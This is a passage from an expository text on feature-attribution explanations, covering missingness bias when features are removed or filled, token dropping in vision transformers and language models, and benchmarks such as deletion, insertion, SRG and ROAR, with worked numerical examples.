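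The inputs used in this training also only approximate those used in an explanation, because training removes words at random, while a search chooses which words to remove. Matching them exactly would require searching for an explanation of every training example, which could take up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model. Hase and colleagues used real explanations only in the last round of training, but the resulting models were sometimes no more robust than standard ones.

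### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

The effect of missing parts is easier to see in photographs. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches in a picture of a flatworm and gave the picture to a ResNet-50. They removed patches at random, most prominent first, or least prominent first. The network predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". It evidently responded more to the pattern of black squares, which is introduced evidence, than to the visible parts of the animal.

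Jain and colleagues define missingness bias as a systematic shift in predictions caused by the way features are removed. They measured it on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. With half of the patches blacked out at random, a ResNet-50 predicted a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", far too often. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least prominent patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the picture was gone, the new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones. Filling the patches with the average colour or random colours gave similar results. Blurring them caused less bias but left many objects recognisable.

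A vision transformer can avoid the fill. It cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token that also encodes its position. The attention layers accept any number of tokens, so the user can delete some before the first attention layer without replacing them. On the three altered pictures of the flatworm, the vision transformer ViT-S predicted "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once.

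Dropping tokens still gives the network an input unlike its training data, which contained only complete pictures. The remaining tokens also keep their position codes, so removing a fish-shaped region leaves a fish-shaped gap that the network could in principle detect. Still, there is good evidence that the network handles missing tokens well. Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 and the ViT-S with half of the patches removed at random. This greatly changed how the ResNet-50 responded to missing patches but made little difference to the ViT-S.

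Part of the advantage comes from the architecture rather than from dropping tokens. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the patches for the ViT-S too, it was much less biased than the ResNet-50, though more biased than when they dropped the tokens.

To measure the effect on explanations, they ran LIME on the ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. The lists overlapped only slightly more than random lists would, so changing the colour replaced most of the patches that counted as important. The ViT-S drops tokens instead of filling patches with a colour, so LIME's perfect consistency across colours on that model is guaranteed and doesn't show that its explanations are correct.

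In a second, more informative experiment, Jain and colleagues removed the patches that an explanation ranked highest and counted how many predictions changed. The ResNet-50's own LIME explanations did no better than random rankings or explanations made for the ViT-S. Masks from Fong and Vedaldi's gradient search, using a black fill, also did no better. For the ViT-S, its own explanations changed the most predictions, followed by those of an identical network trained with another seed. Once the ResNet-50 was retrained with missing patches, its own explanations also changed the most predictions.

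A token is either present or absent, so token dropping does not work with soft masks, and a gradient search cannot use it directly. The patches also limit the detail of the result, because Jain and colleagues drop a whole patch if a region covers any part of it.

### Is the retrained model the one to explain?

Jain and colleagues raise the objection that a retrained model is a surrogate, and what is true of it may not be true of the original. Their results for the ResNet-50 support this, since retraining changed its behaviour considerably. If a bank refused a loan using one model, an explanation drawn from another model trained with missing columns may not give the reason for the refusal.

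Hase and colleagues avoid the problem by using the retrained model for the task itself. The explanation then describes the model that makes the decisions, though accuracy drops by about 0.7 points. This works well for a developer who has not yet released a model, but it doesn't help an outside auditor or anyone investigating a decision that an existing model has made.

A surrogate can be trained to reproduce the original model's outputs from incomplete inputs. If the training removes features at random and penalises squared errors, the best possible surrogate returns the same average as conditional replacement, but once trained it needs only one run per region. It also shares the drawback of conditional replacement. Its output can depend on a feature that the original model never uses, even if the two models agree on complete inputs.

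A smaller intervention leaves the model unchanged and corrects only its outputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, add a single linear layer that turns the outputs z into Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction for an altered input matches the model's prediction for the complete one. For a brain scan classifier with four classes, W and b contain only 20 numbers in total. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each share of features removed, because removing more features increases the bias.

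Suppose a classifier gives a scan log-odds of 2 for a tumour, and blacking out the irrelevant edges lowers this to −1, which flips the prediction to "healthy". A correction layer that adds 2 to the log-odds of altered scans restores the tumour prediction, so the edges no longer count as a destroying region. But if covering the tumour itself also lowers the log-odds to −1, the layer restores the prediction in that case too. It receives only the classifier's outputs, so it treats lost evidence and bias the same way when they produce the same output.

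If a model has a single log-odds score s, the corrected score is a · s + b. When a is positive and every altered input gets the same correction, the order of their scores stays the same. The correction can change which regions flip the prediction, but not which of two regions lowers the score more. With several classes, the correction can also change the order of the scores.

Sridhar and colleagues tested the method on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. They measured bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after removal. This measure misses errors that cancel out. If half of the scans show a tumour and the model swaps all its predictions, the class frequencies stay the same and the measured bias is zero.

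By this measure, their separate corrections often did better than retraining the whole model, while a single correction for all shares usually did worse. Built-in support for missing values did not always help. XGBoost, a tree-based method that accepts empty cells, had more bias on two of the three tabular datasets when they left cells empty than when they filled them with averages. Accepting empty cells is evidently not enough if the model's training has not taught it what they mean.

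### Hiding words from large language models

Users of large language models can rarely retrain them, so researchers who want to know which words of a prompt mattered usually remove words from the prompt and leave the model unchanged. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces words of a question with the padding token, a symbol normally used to fill up short texts. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) hides tokens with the attention mask, because deleting them would shift the other words and might change how the text is split into tokens. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets attention weights to zero to remove whole steps from a model's written reasoning.

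An attention mask removes a word completely only if it applies from the start. If it applies only while the model writes its answer, the model's representations of later words in the prompt may already contain information from the hidden word.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token and describes this as a way to avoid off-distribution artefacts. Earlier measurements contradict this for at least one language model. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) studied two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. They had trained one to classify film reviews, and the other was the standard version trained to follow instructions.

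They removed 10% to 50% of the tokens and measured how probable the result was under the model. They counted a text as off-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original reviews. They also tested an editor, a second language model that fills the gaps with new words meant to change the label. The table gives the share of texts that were off-distribution. For this table, they removed the words that changed the prediction most when zeroed out one at a time.

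| Removal method | Trained on reviews | Trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| Unknown-word token | 1.8% | 97.3% |
| Mask token | 0.5% | 93.3% |
| Attention mask | 0.1% | 62.6% |
| Editor based on Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Editor based on GPT-J | 2.0% | 10.9% |

Replacing words with the mask token was one of the two best removal methods for BERT, which was trained to fill in hidden words. Gemma was trained to predict the next word, and its instruction-following version classified nearly all texts with mask tokens as abnormal. A removal method that suits one language model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

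The low figures for the version trained on reviews are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh see them as a sign of resilience, but they also cite evidence that training on a single task weakens a model's general knowledge of language, which it needs to recognise unnatural text. The figures may therefore be low because the model became worse at detecting damaged text, even if it handles such text no better.

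Deletion disturbed the instruction-following version less than the special tokens did, but it can change a sentence's meaning. Deleting "not" from "the film was not bad" reverses the meaning and leaves a fluent sentence. The change in the score then reflects the new meaning, and "not" may seem more important than it would if the input only indicated that a word was missing there.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also ranked several explanation methods by how few words had to be replaced to change the prediction. For the version trained on reviews, the rankings were similar whichever removal method they used. For the instruction-following version, the three editors gave similar rankings, but the other removal methods often gave different ones. These rankings compare explanation methods, so they don't directly show which words gain or lose importance.

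In one example, Sridhar and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, a medical question with four drugs as possible answers, and used LIME to rank the words by importance. After they corrected for missingness bias, "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and "pain" became more important, while "suprapubic", which describes a part of the body, became less so. Blood in the urine is a typical sign of poisoning by one of the four drugs, so the new ranking is medically plausible. But this is one selected question, and they note that medical experts have not checked the result. The ranking could also be plausible without reflecting which words the model actually used.

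A language model can also supply the replacements itself. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a word by removing the information it contributes to the probability of the response, using the model's own next-token probabilities. This is equivalent to averaging over the words that could have stood in that position, so it is another form of conditional replacement. The method needs no special token or second model. But a word that the rest of the prompt makes obvious, such as "York" in "New York City", will score low even if the model relies on it.

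All these methods need many runs of the model if the prompt is long. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reduces this computation by training a predictor that uses the model's attention weights to estimate the effect of removing tokens. Once trained, the predictor is fast, but it estimates the effect of the particular removal method used to make its training examples, including any bias that method introduced.

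## Testing an explanation with the same kind of replacement

Nobody knows the true ranking of features for a trained network, so researchers usually check an explanation by replacing features again. The deletion test replaces the feature that the explanation ranks highest, then the top two, and so on until nothing of the input remains. The insertion test starts with a fully replaced input and restores the features in the same order. With d features, the two scores are:

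deletion = f(top 1 replaced) + f(top 2 replaced) + … + f(all d replaced)

insertion = f(only top 1 kept) + f(only top 2 kept) + … + f(all d kept)

A good ranking should make the model's score fall early in the deletion test and rise early in the insertion test, so lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Many papers divide the sums by d and call them areas under a curve.

Like the explanation, both tests need a replacement rule. The earlier two-pixel model, 0.4 + x₂ − x₁ at the input (0, 0.3), shows the consequences.

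| Fill in the test | Deletion score, x₁ ranked first | Deletion score, x₂ ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.10 | 0.40 + 0.40 = **0.80** |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.20 + 0.40 = **0.60** | 0.90 + 0.40 = 1.30 |

Occlusion ranks x₂ first when the fill is black and x₁ first when it is mid-grey. Each ranking therefore passes the test that uses the same fill and fails the other.

The same is true of every linear model. With a fill r, replacing feature i lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight, and these drops add up. The first feature to go stays replaced for all d steps, so its drop counts d times. The second drop counts d − 1 times, and so on:

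deletion = d · f(x) − (d · first drop + (d − 1) · second drop + … + 1 · last drop)

The deletion test's score is lowest when the largest drop comes first. Occlusion measures these drops, so no ranking can beat occlusion with the fill that the test uses. Occlusion with that fill also wins the insertion test. Schlegel and Hänsch had this problem with radar images, because their test repainted water with one of the fills they were comparing. Chang and colleagues checked their fills on pictures that their own generator had completed, which raises a similar doubt.

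### How eleven fills change the ranking

Deep networks are not linear, so the size of the effect has to be measured by experiment. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 explanation methods, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. They repeated the test with eleven different fills. Five were plain colours: zero, a random colour, the average or median colour of the dataset, and the average colour of the picture. Two were kinds of noise, and two shuffled pixels, either across the whole picture or locally. The last two broke the picture into waves of different widths and scrambled either the strengths of the waves or their positions.

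The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill. A researcher can therefore look for a fill that favours their new method, and a reader who sees results for only one fill can't tell whether this happened.

The insertion test looked much better, ranking the methods in a fairly stable order across 14,000 explanations and all 11 fills. But Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data. They measured closeness by comparing the network's internal description of an altered image with that of the nearest training image.

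The difference comes from when the score is high. In a deletion test, it is high at the start, while most of the picture is intact. In an insertion test with a good ranking, it becomes high after a few steps, while most of the picture is still fill. Picard and colleagues suggest that the insertion test mainly rewards methods that quickly bring the network back to inputs it can handle. If so, the stable order reflects how the network responds to damaged pictures at least as much as what it uses in intact ones. The stability also depends on the network. With a vision transformer, nine fills and 6,000 explanations, the insertion ranking varied somewhat more, and the deletion ranking was as unreliable as before.

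### A zero fill and a noise fill in a linear model

Picard and colleagues also argue that the problem does not come from the complexity of deep networks, and they state two results for linear models. The first is that input-times-gradient, which multiplies each feature's value by its weight, gives the best ranking when the fill is zero. Integrated gradients and occlusion give the same order here if they also use zero, and so does RISE, which averages the score over random masks that keep the feature. The second is that the plain gradient, which in a linear model is the weight, gives the best ranking when the fill adds random noise between 0 and 1. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gives the same order.

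We can check both results with the model 2x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (0.9, 0.2), where the score is 2.4. Input-times-gradient gives 1.8 and 0.6, so it ranks x₁ first. The gradient gives 2 and 3, so it ranks x₂ first. The table shows the expected deletion scores.

| Replacement | x₁ first | x₂ first |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0.6 + 0 = **0.6** | 1.8 + 0 = 1.8 |
| Add noise with an average of 0.5 | 3.4 + 4.9 = **8.3** | 3.9 + 4.9 = 8.8 |
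| Add noise with an average of 0 | 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8 | 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8 |
| Add noise with an average of −0.5 | 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3 | 0.9 − 0.1 = **0.8** |

The first result is correct, but the second is reversed for the noise they describe. Noise between 0 and 1 adds 0.5 on average, which raises the score by half the feature's weight. Altering the features with the smallest weights first therefore gives the lowest deletion score, and the plain gradient gives the worst possible order. The plain gradient gives the best order only if the noise has a negative average.

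The mistake is in the signs in the proofs. The proof for the zero fill omits a minus sign from the sum, but its conclusion (largest first) is the one the correct sum would give. The proof for noise draws the same conclusion from a sum that should have no minus sign.

The experiments also used a different kind of noise, which replaced the pixels instead of adding to them. For a linear model, the best ranking would then order the pixels by wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5), which is neither of the two rankings in the propositions. The broader claim still holds after these corrections, because the best ranking in the table changes with the fill.

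### Removing information while staying realistic

Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove the information in the region while keeping the picture close to the training data. They measured how much information a fill removed by the drop in the logits, the network's raw class scores before it turns them into probabilities. None of the existing fills did both well, and those that removed more information produced pictures less like the training data. A ResNet-50 confidently assigned classes to most pictures made entirely of fill, so fill alone can act as evidence for a class.

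Some conflict between the two aims seems unavoidable. Every ImageNet training picture shows something that belongs to a class, so a picture with nothing to classify is unlike all of them.

Picard and colleagues advise against using a generative fill for testing, even though it would keep the pictures realistic. In one of their examples, a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, so a correct explanation ranks the snow first. The test removes the snow, but the generator puts it back. The score hardly falls, and the correct explanation fails the test. In another example, the generator produced almost the same picture from a mask of scattered pixels as from a mask with a clear structure, so both masks got the same deletion score.

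They propose a fill made for the network under test. A search looks for a picture that makes all the outputs of the network's last hidden layer zero, so that only the constants in the final layer determine the logits. To keep the picture fairly natural, the search fixes the strength of each wave at its average over the dataset and adjusts only the waves' positions, or phases φ:

minimise ‖ h( F⁻¹( s · e^(iφ) ) ) ‖²

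Here h is the network up to its last hidden layer, s is the list of average strengths, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into a picture. For a given departure from the training data, this fill removed more information than the fixed fills.

Picard and colleagues improved the two quantities they chose to measure, but this doesn't show that the test now ranks explanations correctly. A whole fill picture may give zeros, but a patch of it next to half a dog might not, because the network combines the two. The fills they made for nine networks also differed greatly, so a comparison between networks would use a different replacement for each.

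### A score that removes from both ends

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tried to make the rankings agree by changing the test instead of the fill. They first measured each fill's reliability by replacing patches at random, without using an explanation to choose them, and averaging the probability of the original class over all amounts of replacement. They call a fill reliable if this average is high, because that means the network can still use what remains of the picture.

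Fills from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, were the most reliable by this measure. Patches from other photographs did badly, even though every patch was real, because they didn't fit the rest of the picture. The choice of fill changed the average far more than anything else, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the patches. The network still mattered, as a ResNet-50 trained with a more elaborate recipe was often unaffected by patches of average colour that disrupted the standard version.

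However, the probability also stays high if a generator restores the removed evidence, as happened with the freight car. Blücher and colleagues say the measure tracks how much information about the original picture the network can still access. Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove that information, so the same fill can rate well by one paper's standard and badly by the other's.

The measure does explain part of the disagreement between tests. Let R be the average probability under random removal. A perfect explanation can lower the deletion score from R to 0 at best, and can raise the insertion score from R to 1. If R is 0.2, the deletion test has only 0.2 to distinguish good explanations from random ones, while the insertion test has 0.8. If R is 0.7, the deletion test has more room. Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two in the symmetric relevance gain:

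SRG = (insertion − R) + (R − deletion) = insertion − deletion

R cancels out, and a random ranking scores zero. They describe the insertion part as removing the least important features first, which produces the same altered pictures in reverse order.

They tested several common explanation methods and a random ranking on 100 ImageNet pictures, using 40 combinations of five fills, four numbers of patches and two networks. Across these combinations, the deletion test put the methods in 17 different orders, the insertion test in 23 and the symmetric score in only seven. Those seven differed mainly in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

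This reduces the noise in the comparison but can't remove the circularity. In a linear model, the same ranking scores best on both the deletion and insertion tests, and therefore on the difference between them, and that ranking still depends on the fill. Blücher and colleagues provide evidence of this for a real network, for which they computed Shapley values with four fills and tested each version with the same four. The table shows how far each version's SRG fell below that of the version whose fill matched the test.

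| Fill in the test | Shapley: average colour | Shapley: other photographs | Shapley: a colour from the picture | Shapley: surrounding pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Other photographs | 0.065 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| A colour from the picture | 0.007 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Surrounding pixels | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0 |

The matching version came first in three rows and was almost level with the winner in the fourth, but its advantage was limited. When the test filled the gap by extending the surrounding pixels into it, the matching Shapley values scored 0.47 and the worst mismatched ones 0.40. The best competing method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the score backwards through the network, reached 0.35. Shapley values therefore kept their lead even with a mismatched fill, which is better evidence for them than a lead in a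 matched test.

Picard and colleagues then applied the symmetric score to 12 methods and ten fills and found it about as unstable as deletion and insertion. They think Blücher and colleagues saw more stability because the fills in that earlier study removed little information. This may be right, but the two studies also used different methods, so the fills may not explain the whole difference.

### Which parts of the pipeline matter

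Each named method has its own way of dividing the picture and its own number of test runs, so comparing whole methods can make differences caused by these choices look like effects of the formula. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) separated the methods into parts and recombined them into more than 300 pipelines. They scored each pipeline with the SRG on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks, which took close to a billion runs of the networks.

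The formula that turns the runs into importances made little difference when there were enough runs. With 4,000 or 8,000 random masks per picture, the average SRG was 25.6% for RISE, 25.8% for LIME's formula and 24.0% for KernelSHAP's. The choice of masks mattered more. KernelSHAP's score fell to 18.8% with its normal choice, which starts with masks that replace very few or nearly all of the segments.

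With only 50 random masks, the formula did matter. RISE scored 16.0%, but LIME and KernelSHAP scored 6.8%, presumably because they had to fit about as many weights as they had observations.

Irregular segments that followed the colours in the picture did better than a square grid, raising RISE's average score from 15.8% to 18.0%. Smoothing raised the grid's score from 15.8% to 17.8%. It blends the numbers of neighbouring segments instead of giving one number to a whole segment.

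Pihlgren and Främling always replaced segments with the average colour of ImageNet, and their test used the average colour of the picture, which is nearly the same. Their study therefore compares the other choices with the fill held almost constant, so its results don't show that the fill is unimportant.

### Training a new network after the removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used retraining to keep the effect of unfamiliar inputs out of the deletion test. Their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

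1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Lower accuracy counts in the method's favour.

There is a strong case for retraining a network on altered pictures before testing it on them. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still held enough information for most of them to be recognised, and most of the drop came from their unfamiliar look. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting to average out chance.

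They also tried artificial data with 16 features, four of which were informative. With the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative ones first, accuracy fell early if the model wasn't retrained, as if the ranking were good. If the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone.

On photographs, three popular methods did worse than a random ranking: plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method). VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine gradients from noisy copies of the photograph, did far better.

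Retraining changes what the test measures, though. Hase and colleagues explained the same model they had trained with gaps, whereas ROAR ranks pixels with one network and tests the ranking with others. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model. But a new network may need information that the old one ignored. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ordinary deletion as measuring one particular model, and ROAR as more of an indicator of the dataset's key features.

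Duplicated evidence causes the opposite error. If a picture contains two dogs and the explanation marks only one as important, the new network can still learn from the other after that dog is removed, so accuracy stays high. Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy is gone, which testing at several removal percentages might reveal. The survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) still lists correlated features as a case in which ROAR judges relevance wrongly.

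### What the successors repair

Another weakness of ROAR is that the outline of the removed region can reveal what the picture shows. If an explanation marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem with a test called Remove and Debias (ROAD), which replaces the pixels in a way that makes the result depend less on the outline. It also avoids about 99% of the computation needed for retraining. A test of this kind can use the original network, but its result again depends on how the removed pixels are filled in.

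Song, Cha and Seo found a weakness in both tests in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a workshop in 2026). They blurred finished importance maps without using the model or the picture. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

A two-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose the label always equals x₁, and x₂ is unrelated to it. Some models rely on x₁ and others on x₂, and the explanation correctly identifies the feature each model uses. Removing that feature destroys the information about the label only when the feature is x₁. If a program changes every explanation to "x₁", the explanations no longer contain any information about the models. But removing the identified feature now always destroys the information about the label, so ROAR scores the changed explanations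 higher than the correct ones.

For photographs, the shape of the mask matters. Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a dataset of bird species. The retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when they removed scattered random pixels, but only 28.2% when they removed one random rectangle of the same area. Neither mask contains any information about a model, so a method can score much better just by marking compact areas. This may partly explain why VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did so well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects.

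The blurring result also has a less critical interpretation. Averaging neighbouring values can cancel noise, so a blurred map may rank areas better even though it contains less information overall. This interpretation doesn't apply to the comparison of pixels and rectangles.

Other tests change the unit that they remove. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) keeps the retraining but is meant to give a result that does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the input, whereas ROAR removes single pixels. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) returns to large patches. It first trains the network on pictures with one patch missing, then deletes each patch in turn, records the drop in the output, and checks whether the explanation ranks the patches by the size of these drops. The position of the missing patch can't reveal the class because it doesn't depend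 on the picture, and the network has already been trained on such gaps.

This repairs both the unfamiliar look and the leak. But the reference order is itself produced by occlusion, one patch at a time, in a network trained to accept it. Occlusion with the same patches and fill would therefore get a perfect result by definition, and in an image of two Pomeranians, both dogs would again look unimportant. Among the 23 methods in this test, integrated gradients could beat several methods based on perturbation or class activation maps, whereas in ROAR they had done worse than a random ranking. The networks and units of removal also differ, so the two results do not contradict each other, but neither shows how good integrated gradients are in general.

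### What passing a test establishes

These tests are most useful for comparing explanations that try to measure the same quantity. In Pihlgren and Främling's experiments, increasing the number of random masks from 50 to several thousand raised LIME's score from 6.8% to 25.8%. The fill stayed the same, so the improvement shows that 50 masks had given a poor estimate of the intended quantity. A deletion test that uses the same fill as the explanation can also reveal a failed search or a careless approximation.

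Testing an explanation with the same kind of replacement that produced it can't show which quantity was the right one to estimate. For example, a model might output x₁ on data where x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁ and the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common. Of two explanations of the input (1, 1), one ranks x₁ first and the other ranks x₂ first.

| Test | x₁ ranked first | x₂ ranked first |
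|---|---|---|
| Deletion score, zero fill | 0 + 0 = **0** | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Deletion score, conditional replacement | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Accuracy of a new model without the top feature | 100% | 100% |

The zero fill picks out x₁, the column the software reads. Conditional replacement gives a tie because either column predicts the output equally well. Retraining also gives a tie, because a new model can learn the label from whichever column is left, and its 100% accuracy makes both explanations look worthless. All three results are correct, but an auditor looking for a forbidden column would learn what they need only from the first.
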